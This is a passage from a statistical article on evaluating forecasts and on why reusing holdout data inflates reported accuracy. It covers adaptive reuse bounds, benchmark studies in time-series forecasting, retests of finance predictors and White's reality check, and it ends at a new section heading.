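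The same weights can make the Diebold-Mariano test more powerful. In simulations with 100 fitting observations and 20 forecasts, they also lowered its false rejection rate from 9.8% to 7.2%, closer to the intended 5%. But Staněk's estimator works only with the fixed and rolling schemes, and it estimates the error of a model fitted on R observations, without correcting for the improvement from refitting on all T.

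### The choices and the shared data that remain

Rolling-origin evaluation still needs a first origin, which is itself a split point. Hansen and Timmermann re-estimated the model at every test month in their tests, but searching over the first origin still produced extra false findings. The significance tests over all cuts address that search. The other methods replace the split point with different settings, such as the number of folds, the length of the gap or the 60% and 10% in repeated holdout. An analyst can try several values for these settings and report the best result, just as they can with split points.

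Adding rounds also doesn't add months of data. In the 120-month example, ten rounds of repeated holdout produce 120 scores, all from months 73 to 120. Those 48 months contain only four non-overlapping 12-month periods, and any two randomly placed test years have a slightly better than even chance of overlapping. In cross-validation each month is scored once, but with ten folds any two fits share eight of their nine training folds. Because of this overlap, a standard error that treats the rounds as independent will usually be too small.

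Krüger and Plett studied German growth forecasts with 1,307 forecast errors but only 32 target years. Unexpected events in a year affect the errors of all forecasts for that year. They also ran simulations that used such errors to build prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a given probability. For three of their four methods, 500 errors from 60 years gave slightly better intervals than 1,000 errors from 30 years, and the fourth did equally well with both.

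If an analyst uses a score to choose a model, it is a validation score, however many periods it averages, and it is likely to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. To separate choice from testing, the analyst could choose a model using rolling origins within months 1 to 96, refit it on all 96 months and score it once on months 97 to 120. However, the final test then depends on a single split point again.

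## Why does a holdout set lose its value once it has been used?

Many teachers of forecasting tell students to use test data only once. LeDataSciFi's course page *Model evaluation via Out-of-Sample (OOS)* gives an example with 20 years of data. The analyst compares any number of models on the first 17 years, picks one, and applies it once to the last three years.

### The condition behind the rule

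A test MSE is an unbiased estimate of a model's expected squared error only if nobody used knowledge of the test period to choose the model. Unbiased means that the scores are right on average over many such tests, although luck can make any one score far too low or too high.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the condition for a valid holdout estimate as independence between the model and the holdout data. In a time series, the fitting and test periods are rarely fully independent, because neighbouring values resemble each other. The argument still holds if the model is chosen using only what was known at the split point, because the part of the test period that earlier data could not predict then cannot have influenced the choice.

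An analyst can use a test period in three ways:

- Score one fixed model. The score is unbiased.
- Score several models fixed in advance and report the best. The reported error is too low on average, but an analyst who kept the full list can estimate by how much.
- Score a model, revise it in light of the result, and score it again. This is adaptive reuse. The revised model depends on the test data, and there is no complete list of the models that the analyst might have tried.

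Even a single fixed model's test score is unbiased only if the analyst would have reported it whatever it was. Suppose many analysts each test one model on 24 months of data, and journals publish only the MSEs that fall below that model's expected error. The published MSEs will then be about 21% too low on average, although nobody used a test period twice.

### What counts as a use

Information from the test period can influence a model even if the model is never fitted to that data. Dwork and colleagues say this can happen through tuning, selecting predictors, checking when to stop training, and decisions an analyst makes between runs. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) adds the choice of thresholds and regions. Dropping the regions where a model scored badly improves its score without improving its forecasts.

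Looking at a plot of the holdout set also counts as using it. If an analyst plots all 120 months, notices a jump in month 105 and picks a model that adapts quickly to new levels, the test on months 97 to 120 will overstate that model's accuracy, even though the analyst has not computed any scores. Reading in someone else's paper that a method did well on those months has the same effect. The Economist (2015) gives the example of researchers who design an investment strategy to avoid bank shares in 2007 and 2008.

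Computing a score on the test period does not count as using it if nobody sees the score. A program could compute test errors every night and store them unread, and the test period would keep its full value.

Repeatedly checking a test as data arrive counts as using the holdout set, even if the models never change. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* with 24 calendar-based trading rules, such as rules for Fridays or for January. They randomly flipped the signs of real returns so that no rule had any skill. Then they tested the rules repeatedly as each history of about 11 years unfolded, and declared success whenever a p-value fell below 0.05. At least one rule passed in 94.5% of 3,000 histories.

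### The best of twenty equal models

Suppose 20 models are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. An analyst scores all 20 on the same 24 months and reports the lowest MSE.

Each MSE has a standard error of √(2/24), or 29% of the noise variance, but most of that noise is common to all the models. Their squared errors have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, so a strike or a boom moves all 20 scores together and hardly affects the ranking. The part that differs between models has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) × √(2/24), or 12.6%. The lowest of 20 independent normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected bias is

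1.87 × √(1 − 0.81) × √(2/24) ≈ 0.24

The winner appears about 24% more accurate than it is. With 96 test months, the figure is about 12%. The same formula gives the bias for other numbers of models:

| Models scored | Bias with 24 test months | Bias with 96 test months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 15% | 7% |
| 20 | 24% | 12% |
| 100 | 32% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 20% |

The bias grows fastest over the first few models. With 24 test months, going from one model to five adds 15 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only nine. *Backtesting & Validation*, a set of lecture slides, replaces the factor 1.87 with √(2 log N) for N models. That approximation is meant for large N. For 20 models it gives 2.45, which overstates the bias by about 30%.

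Choosing among similar models causes less bias. When 20 models have a correlation of 0.99, the best one appears only about 8% too accurate over 24 months. Arnott and colleagues make the same point about investment strategies: 20 nearly identical ones amount to a single attempt. An analyst who tries slightly different settings of one method therefore risks less bias than one who tries 20 different methods.

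A 24% improvement would look impressive, since it is close to the reduction of roughly 26% needed for significance in a single planned comparison with 24 months and a correlation of 0.9. Choosing the winner does no harm here, because all 20 models would forecast equally well. The mistake is reporting the winning score as the model's accuracy. When one model is much better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and the bias in its score is smaller.

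### Counting false findings

For n independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) gives this chance as 40% for ten tests, and it is 64% for twenty.

Tests against a common benchmark are not independent, because an unlucky period for the benchmark makes every model look better by comparison. If the benchmark is as accurate as the 20 equal models, the chance that at least one of them beats it significantly in a one-sided 5% test is about 34% by a normal approximation, the same as for about eight independent tests.

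An analyst who knows the number of tests can correct for it. In one of Harvey and Liu's examples, a strategy has a p-value of 0.0008 on its own, but 0.15 if it was the best of 200 independent attempts.

The count of tests should include those the analyst was prepared to run, even if they were never run. Arnott and colleagues describe a researcher with a list of 20 variables who finds that the first one works, stops, and claims to have run one test. A second researcher goes through the same list in a different order and reaches that variable last. The second would have to correct for 20 tests and discard the finding, although both have the same evidence for it.

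Holding back half of the data does not prevent false discoveries if many strategies are tested on that half. Arnott and colleagues searched for strategies based on the letters in companies' stock-market symbols. One strategy bought shares with S as the third letter and bet against those with U. It earned an abnormal return of nearly 6% a year from 1963 to 2015, and did better in the second half of the period than in the first. Such results are easy to find because, out of 2,000 independent strategies with no merit, about 100 would pass a 5% test on the first half of the data, and about five of those would pass again on the second.

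### Why revising after each score is worse

Freedman's paradox shows how a single adaptive step can produce a false finding. An analyst tests many useless predictors, keeps those with significant t-statistics, fits a new regression with only those, and runs an ordinary F-test on the same data. The test wrongly finds a relationship because it accounts for the predictors in the final regression but not for the ones the analyst discarded. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that standard significance levels do not account for all the analyses someone could have chosen to run or leave out.

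Theorists have worked out how misleading test scores can become when a test set is reused adaptively, mostly for forecasts that are either right or wrong, such as whether sales will rise or fall. The score is the share of n independent test cases that the model gets right. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the two main results. For k models fixed in advance, the largest gap between a test score and the true accuracy grows at most like √(log k / n). When each model may depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow like √(k/n).

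To test 1,000 models instead of 10 with the same worst-case error, an analyst needs about three times as much test data if the models were fixed in advance, but 100 times as much if the test set is reused adaptively.

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains the difference by counting possible models. With 24 test months, a model can get from 0 to 24 forecasts right, so its score has 25 possible values. Each value could lead the analyst to a different second model. That makes 625 possible third models and 25⁹, or about 3.8 trillion, possible tenth models. The analyst builds only ten, but the scores determine which ten, so a guarantee has to cover every model that some sequence of scores could have produced. The logarithm of that number is about k log(n + 1). Substituting it for log k in the first bound gives √(k log(n + 1)/n), which is larger than √(k/n) only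 by a factor of √(log(n + 1)).

A simple procedure reaches the √(k/n) rate with forecasts that have no merit:

1. Create k forecasters that guess "rise" or "fall" at random for every test case.
2. Score them all, and keep those that were right more than half the time.
3. Combine the ones that remain by majority vote.

With 1,000 test cases, the forecasters kept in the second step were right about 51.3% of the time on average. That small advantage is luck, but a vote among many independent forecasters magnifies it on these same cases. The table uses normal approximations to compare the vote with reporting the best guesser. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

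| Random forecasters | Test accuracy of the best one | Test accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

Feldman and colleagues point out that the random forecasters in such an attack are created independently of each other and only the final vote depends on the scores, so one adaptive step is enough. Forecasters do something similar when they test many models, average the ones that did well, and report the average's score on the same test period. That score is biased, even though averaging is often a sensible way to forecast.

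A contestant can learn even more from exact MSEs than from counts of correct forecasts. Suppose a competition hides 24 monthly outcomes and reports the MSE of every entry. One entry forecasts zero for every month, and another changes only the first forecast to 1. Their MSEs differ by (1 − 2y₁)/24, so the contestant can solve for y₁, the first outcome. By doing the same for each of the other months, the contestant knows all 24 outcomes after 25 entries and can submit a perfect forecast.

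So hiding the test data is not enough if people can see the scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) finds that the risk also grows with the number of criteria scored. It studies benchmarks that report only the best result so far, which limits what each new score reveals. With a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data required grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the amount required grows with the square root of the number of entries. This matters for forecasters who publish separate scores for many series and horizons, because a model that is poor overall may still be the best on a particular series or horizon.

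All these results describe the worst case. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary model development comes close to it, and well-known image benchmarks have remained much more reliable after repeated use than the worst case suggests.

### One history, shared by everyone

Reuse is a bigger problem in forecasting than in much of machine learning because test data are scarcer. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, note that many popular benchmarks have about 10,000 test examples. With that many independent examples, reporting the best score among 20 fixed classifiers overstates accuracy by less than one percentage point. Researchers can also build a new image test set by collecting more pictures in the same way, but forecasters can't collect a new sample of a past year such as 2008. Arnott and colleagues count fewer than 700 monthly observations of the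 American economy since 1960, and just over 200 quarterly ones.

Serial dependence further reduces the information in the test set. If the squared errors have a serial correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 models appears about 20% too accurate over 96 test months, compared with 12% if they are uncorrelated.

Researchers in the same field also tend to use the same test periods. For example, the weather, traffic and electricity records that Raum and colleagues used belong to what *Training on the Future* (2026) describes as the standard suite for long-term forecasting. Each new team knows which designs have already done well on those dates, so the field as a whole can reuse a test period adaptively even if each team tests only once. In finance, Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that researchers have tested as explanations of stock returns, and they assume that many more attempts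 went unreported.

Data from another country may not be a fresh test either. Arnott and colleagues warn that a false pattern in American shares may also appear in Canada or Britain over the same years, because the markets move together.

Fresh data arrive only as time passes. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* counts only real-time forecasts and the years after training as fully out-of-sample. It notes that forecasters who used physics-based weather models often froze a new model and then evaluated it in real time. That is practical for daily weather, where a year brings 365 new next-day forecasts, but replacing 24 months of sales data takes two years. Using up a test period is therefore a greater loss when new data take longer to replace it.

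### When a model fails its only test

Suppose an analyst follows the rule, scores one model on months 97 to 120, and finds that it forecasts worse than the benchmark. Read strictly, the rule then allows the analyst only to report the failure. This can seem wasteful, because good models often fail short tests. If a model's true MSE is 10% lower than the benchmark's and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it will lose in about 28% of 24-month tests. Arnott and colleagues acknowledge that researchers discard some good models for this reason.

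The analyst can still keep the model under this rule. A narrow loss over 24 months is weak evidence against it, and someone with good theoretical reasons to trust the model, or strong validation results, could reasonably go on using it. But they should report the loss, because published scores become biased in the way described earlier when analysts leave out their failures.

Whether the analyst can fix the model and test it again depends on the fix. Suppose the failure leads the analyst to discover that the program had shifted one predictor by a month. This error has only one correction, and the analyst would have made it after a good score too. The new score is then nearly as trustworthy as a first one. Still, analysts look harder for mistakes after a bad result than after a good one, which favours their own models. They should report both scores and check the benchmark as carefully as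 their own models.

Suppose instead that the model missed the jump in month 105, and the analyst adds a term that handles such jumps. The revised model will do better on months 97 to 120 because the analyst designed it with those months in mind. Its new score is weak evidence of how well it will predict the next jump, which may look different.

Zhang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the analyst thinks of a new model the night after the only test, and it then does much better on the validation data. They conclude that the analyst no longer has a test set for the new model. This is too strict if the first score had no influence on the idea, because reporting the better of two fixed models creates a bias of only about 7% in the 24-month example, and the analyst could correct for it. But nobody, including the analyst, can verify where the idea came from, so the strict rule is safer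 when the test period is short or the decision is important.

The analyst can also leave the failed model unchanged and wait for more data. Testing it at the 5% level after 24 months, and again on all 48 months if it fails, gives a false rejection rate of about 8%. This increase is small and known, unlike the increase from revising the model on the old test period. But collecting another 24 observations takes two years for a monthly series and 24 years for an annual one.

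## How much does repeated use distort results in practice?

The worst-case results in the previous section assume that an analyst exploits every score. Many researchers only try a few dozen settings for a model and keep the one that scores best. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much it matters whether researchers choose those settings on test or validation data.

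The researchers tested eight models on each of two image tasks and three text tasks. In each of 30 rounds per model, they drew new fitting, validation and test data and trained the model with 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then picked the version with the highest validation accuracy and the version with the highest test accuracy. The inflation is the test accuracy of the second version minus that of the first, and it can't be negative because both come from the same 30 candidates.

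| Task | Examples in total | Average inflation (points) | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 |
| Digits as short signals (MNIST-1D) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |

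In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's accuracy from round to round. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because random variation can raise or lower a model's score, while tuning on the test set never lowers it. The inflation tends to be larger where data are scarcer, although the CIFAR-10 models are about 94% accurate, which leaves less room for chance variation.

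When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking by average accuracy stayed the same on three tasks. On the other two, one pair of nearly equal models changed places. The best model never changed, because tuning raised all eight scores by similar amounts.

However, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking when they were tuned on the test set and compared with rivals tuned on validation data. On RTE, for example, tuning on the test set raises the language model BERT from 67.9% to 69.6%, past two rivals with 68.4% and 68.5%. Fregonara and colleagues call such comparisons unfair and ask researchers who tune on test data to say so.

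The preserved rankings depend on the experiment's design. Every model had exactly 30 tries, and the settings were random, so no score influenced which settings were tried next. Using earlier scores to guide later choices could inflate the scores more. The rankings also average over 30 rounds, whereas a published comparison often uses one split. Within a single round, tuning on the test set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average, though drawing new data reordered more. Most forecasting models predict quantities. Fregonara and colleagues did not test such models, but they cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse for them.

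### New test sets for old benchmarks

Earlier studies had found that image benchmarks stayed surprisingly reliable despite repeated use. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept roughly the same order. The newest models were still the best on the new test sets, even though they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from slight differences between the old and new photographs.

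*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of this durability to the similarity of the models. On average, two models from a set of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if they had erred independently. When models are this similar, picking the one with the best test score inflates that score only a little.

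A larger test set can also withstand more reuse. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 photographs are enough to measure about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, if researchers fix all the models in advance. Allowing for similarity between the models roughly quadruples that number. Feldman and colleagues add that having many categories makes a test set harder to exploit.

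Forecasting models are also often similar, but few forecasters have close to 50,000 independent test cases. With that many cases and the ImageNet models' average accuracy of 75.6%, the standard error of a score is about 0.8% of the error rate. The standard error of an MSE over 24 independent months is 29% of the MSE.

With so little data, a ranking can be uncertain even before anyone reuses the test data. *Learning to forecast* (2022) analyses a live challenge that covered a German share index, temperature and wind. It resampled the forecast dates 10,000 times to see how the contest might have turned out in other periods. The actual winner came first in only 48.5% of these resamples, and the runner-up in 31.8%.

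### Choosing one setting on the test data

Long-horizon forecasting is the part of the field most like the image benchmarks. Researchers compare neural networks on the same few public datasets, usually at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025) report in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* that many published results rely on "peeking", which means choosing settings by their test scores.

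They measured the effect for one setting, the look-back length, which is how much recent history a model receives as input. They compared their own simple network with two more elaborate models, DUET and iTransformer, on seven datasets at four horizons, and ran everything ten times. They chose each model's look-back length from four or five candidates in two ways, first by test score and then by validation score. The last column below shows the average increase in each model's test MSE, over the 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, when the length was chosen by validation score instead of test score.

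| Model | Best when chosen on test data | Best when chosen on validation data | Average rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 19 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 1.7% |
| DUET | 6 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 3.3% |
| iTransformer | 3 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 3.0% |

These increases are small, but so are the differences between the models. With peeking, DUET's MSE was on average only 1.1% above the simple network's. On ETTh2, one of four datasets from electricity transformers, DUET beat the simple network at three of the four horizons with peeking and at none without it. So the ranking changed even though every model received the same treatment, whereas most of the rankings in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment stayed the same.

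One reason is that choosing the length on test data helped some models more than others. For forecasts 720 hours ahead on the related dataset ETTh1, choosing it on validation data instead raised iTransformer's MSE by 42% and DUET's by 16%, and left the simple network's unchanged. The usual test period for this dataset is about four months, which contains only four separate 720-hour stretches, so a few unusual weeks can determine which length looks best.

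Luck explains only part of this gap. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data at random from the same pool, so the two differed only by chance. In a time series, the test period comes later and the series may have changed by then, so a look-back length that suited the validation months may really be worse in the test period. Whether the cause is luck or a change in the series, choosing the length by its test score makes the reported score too good, because nobody forecasting at the split point could have known which length to choose.

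The fairer procedure favoured Sun and colleagues' own network. They applied it in only one setting, and may have made other design choices after seeing results on these public datasets. Elsewhere in the study, using a separate linear model for each series gave the lowest error at all four horizons on both the weather and exchange-rate data. But each linear model had its own look-back length, while the neural networks had one for the whole dataset. If Sun and colleagues chose these lengths on test data, as in their main comparison, the linear models had many more chances to get a low error by luck.

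### When the leader depends on the setup

Researchers also choose the datasets, the horizons and how thoroughly to tune each model, and any of these choices can affect which model wins. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested five leading models on 14 datasets. They gave every model 40 trials per search, chose its settings on validation data, and trained more than 3,500 networks.

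The papers that introduced these models had reported large leads. TimeXer had the lowest MSE in 86% of cases in its own paper, and TimeMixer had the lowest in 81% or 94% of cases in its paper, depending on how the settings were chosen. In the retest, the five models' average MSE ranks ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, close to the 3 that each would average if they all performed equally well.

Brigato and colleagues then showed how easily a paper could still make one model look best. With six of the datasets and four horizons, leaving out one horizon at a time put three different models in first place. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an MSE of 0.57 against 0.71 for the runner-up, but without one dataset of brain recordings the averages were 0.48 and 0.49. Tuning the linear model DLinear for one weather forecast reduced its MSE by 15%, far more than most gaps between leading models.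 An author who tunes a new model carefully but reuses old settings for the models it is compared with can therefore make the new model look better without tuning on the test data.

Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model by combining two of the others. It had the best average rank, which many papers would report as progress, but a test across all six models gave a p-value of 0.95. They still claim that it beat one of the two models it combined, on 11 of 14 datasets. That evidence is weak because an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.057, and this was the strongest of 15 pairwise comparisons. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026) extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks, and again found that slight changes in setup could overturn claims of progress.

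Design details that papers barely mention can matter just as much. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that TimeMixer has some parameters specific to each series, which they could tell only from its code. Removing these parameters raised its MSE on electricity data from 0.151 to 0.180. The four models they compared ranged only from 0.136 to 0.151 with such parameters.

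Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) that this competition rewards specialisation to a few datasets and horizons, and they ask what has truly improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. They don't measure test reuse, but in Sun and colleagues' results, choosing the look-back length on test data lowered the MSE by an average of 0.004 for the simple network and by more than 0.01 for the other two models. Improvements of 0.003 on these datasets are therefore too small to count as evidence unless the authors show that they tuned every model equally and without the test data.

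### Testing published predictors on later data

In finance, later researchers can check a study's claims on returns recorded after the study ended. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) retested 29 variables from 26 papers, along with 17 older ones, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Of the rest, half performed poorly out of sample. An earlier review by Welch and Goyal, *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, was just as discouraging about the older variables.

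A working version of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data to 2020, gives the individual results. The out-of-sample R² is the percentage by which a predictor lowers the MSE compared with forecasting the average past return, so a negative value means the predictor made forecasts worse.

| Predictor | t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
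|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment relative to capital (1991) | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.3% |
| Valuation ratios of many shares (2013) | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.2% |
| Investor sentiment (2015) | 2.66 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −1.2% |
| Variance risk premium (2009) | 0.12 | 1.03 | −0.08 | −8.9% |
| Consumption relative to wealth (2001) | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.6% |

Only nine of the 54 tests in the full list have a t-statistic beyond ±1.96, and only five of those have a positive out-of-sample R².

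The retests include the original data, so only part of each sample is new. According to CXO Advisory's *Extended Sample Tests of Established Equity Premium Predictors* (2021), the original samples ended between 2000 and 2017, leaving three to 20 years of new data. Losing significance can therefore be a weak sign of failure. If a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.0 over 40 years and no effect in the next ten, its t-statistic over all 50 years is about 1.8. If the effect had continued at full strength, the t-statistic would be about 2.2. A coefficient that shrinks to nothing or changes sign in the second half, as in the last two rows, is more worrying.

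### Luck or a changed market?

A predictor may fail on later data because it worked on the earlier data only by chance or because the market changed. Unlike electricity use, financial markets can change because investors read about a pattern and trade on it until it disappears.

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated these causes by timing. They collected 97 characteristics that earlier studies had linked to differences in returns between shares. For each one, they typically simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared the returns in three periods: the original sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

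The average return was 0.58% a month in the original samples. It was 26% lower in the gap between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Luck in the original sample cannot carry over into the gap, and few investors know about the finding by then. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since some of the drop may come from traders who heard of the result before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points they attribute to investors who traded on the published research.

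Other evidence supports that division. After publication, returns were lower for patterns among shares that are cheap and safe to trade. If luck alone explained the patterns, returns would, if anything, be lower among shares with erratic prices, where chance patterns are more likely. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication.

McLean and Pontiff's average reduction of up to 26% is much milder than Goyal and colleagues' results would suggest, but the two studies measure different things. McLean and Pontiff compare many shares with each other in the same month, which gives far more data than one market's return over time, and they exclude time-series predictors. Their average also mixes real patterns with false ones, so it is weak evidence about any single finding. Goyal and colleagues do not separate the causes, so a coefficient that falls to zero in the second half of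 the data could reflect a lucky first half, a market that changed, or investors who learned about the pattern.

For series that aren't affected by publications, a simple benchmark helps to show why the favoured model's error has risen. If the benchmark's error has risen as much, the series has probably become harder to forecast. If only the favoured model has got worse, it's more likely that it was selected by luck, though a relationship that only this model used may also have changed.

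### How many strategies a backtest can bear

Luck alone can quickly produce an impressive record. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a backtest must be, for a given number of attempts, to guard against this. It measures success by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

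Over y years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no merit has a standard error of about 1/√y. If M is the average maximum of N independent standard normal draws, the best of N worthless strategies has an average ratio of M/√y. That reaches 1, which many investors would find attractive, when

y = M²

With two years of data, an analyst can try only seven strategies before the best is expected to look this good even if all of them are worthless. The limit rises to 45 with five years and, by the same formula, to about 700 with ten. These limits apply to independent strategies, not minor variations of one idea.

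Bailey and colleagues note that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot apply such limits. They also find that overfitting can cause losses, not just a lack of gains, when past price moves affect later ones. For example, if unusual gains tend to reverse, a strategy selected because it profited from an extreme run is likely to lose money when that run reverses.

### When reuse does little harm

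The same reasoning gives a rough idea of when the strict rule matters. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and one team tests 30 or 1,000 settings of its method on the test period while the other tests only one. If all the settings are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the formula from the previous section gives the first team this advantage in MSE:

| Independent test forecasts | 30 settings against one | 1,000 settings against one |
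|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 13% |
| 96 | 4% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The size of the test set matters more than the number of trials. Thirty trials could easily explain a 5% lead on a test set of 24 months, but even 1,000 trials could not explain the same lead on 10,000 independent forecasts. Between those extremes, the effect of repeated use depends on how large the true differences between methods are. A method that is 20% better than its rivals will usually still lead after some careless tuning, but the 1% margins in long-horizon forecasting could come from tuning alone, because those datasets contain thousands of rows but far fewer independent forecasts.

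The relaxed view is reasonable for ranking models on a large test set, if each model received about the same number of trials and the leader is well ahead. The strict view is much better supported for a monthly or quarterly series. Even when repeated use preserves the ranking, the ranking doesn't show how large the errors will be. If a shop sets its reserve stock using a test MSE that is 8% too low, it will run out more often than planned, even if it picked the best model.

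## How can test data be used more than once without misleading?

Reusing test data safely always reduces statistical power or takes more time. Planning and honest records are enough for the simplest precautions, but the most reliable ones require waiting for outcomes that have not happened yet.

### Planning and record-keeping

The analyst can compare models on a validation period and keep the test period for one final score, but this shortens the fitting period during the comparison. In the 120-month example, validating on months 73 to 96 leaves 72 months for fitting until the analyst refits the chosen model. For the regression with ten predictors, this raises the estimation penalty from 12% to 16% of the noise variance.

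An analyst who expects to need several tests can divide the test period into parts and use each once. Each score is then noisier. The standard error of an MSE is 29% of the noise variance with 24 independent months, 41% with 12 and 58% with six.

Once a test score influences a model, the test period becomes validation data. The analyst can still use it to fit and choose models, but must use later data for the next final test.

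The analyst should also record every model scored on the test period, including the failures. The record should contain each model's monthly forecasts, because the corrections below need the individual errors as well as the MSE. A program that logs every run is more reliable than memory. Keeping the record takes almost no effort, and without it nobody can later correct for having tried many models.

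### White's reality check

For a known list of models, White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, gives a way to test the best one. "Data snooping" means using the same data more than once to choose or test models. The starting assumption is that no model on the list is truly more accurate than the benchmark. With P test months, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each model and month, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's. Average these differences for each model, and multiply the largest average by √P to get the test statistic.
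2. Build an artificial test period of P months by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random from the real one. Use the same months for every model.
3. For each model, take its average difference over the artificial period and subtract its average over the real one. Multiply the largest result by √P and keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these maximums that exceed the real test statistic.

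The subtraction in step 3 removes each model's real advantage or disadvantage, so the maximums show how good the best model would look by luck if every model only matched the benchmark. Drawing blocks preserves the serial correlation in the errors, and drawing the same months for every model preserves the similarity between models. Comparisons of MSE don't require refitting the models to the artificial data.

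Suppose the benchmark has an MSE of 100, the best model has an MSE of 70, and the difference has a standard error of 15. The lead is two standard errors, so a one-sided test of that model alone gives a p-value of 2.3%. The table shows how the p-value changes when the test accounts for the search for the best model. The calculation uses a normal approximation to the reality check and assumes that all the models, including the benchmark, are equally similar to each other.

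| Models tried | p-value of the best model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 38% |

If the analyst tried 20 models, luck alone would produce a lead this large one time in five. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of models, gives an adjusted p-value of 46% because it ignores the errors that the models share. Correcting for the number of models tried reduces the test's power. To be significant at the 5% level, the best of 20 models needs an MSE of about 60, whereas a single planned model needs about 75.

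White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. There were 3,654 models, one for each combination of three out of 29 indicators, and the benchmark was the average past return. The test period had 758 days, from June 1991 to May 1994.

| Measure | Benchmark | Best model | p-value, best model alone | p-value, search counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.00641 | 0.00637 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
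| Direction predicted correctly | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.004 | 0.204 |

Without the correction, the second result looks like very strong evidence that the direction of the market is predictable. During the search, the p-value fell whenever a new best model appeared. Otherwise it rose slowly, because most of the models made similar forecasts. Testing many similar models therefore weakens a good result less than the number of models suggests.

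These p-values are only approximate because the benchmark is nested in all 3,654 models, and standard tests are unreliable for nested models. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews versions of the test for cases where errors in the estimated coefficients matter.

### When the list contains poor models

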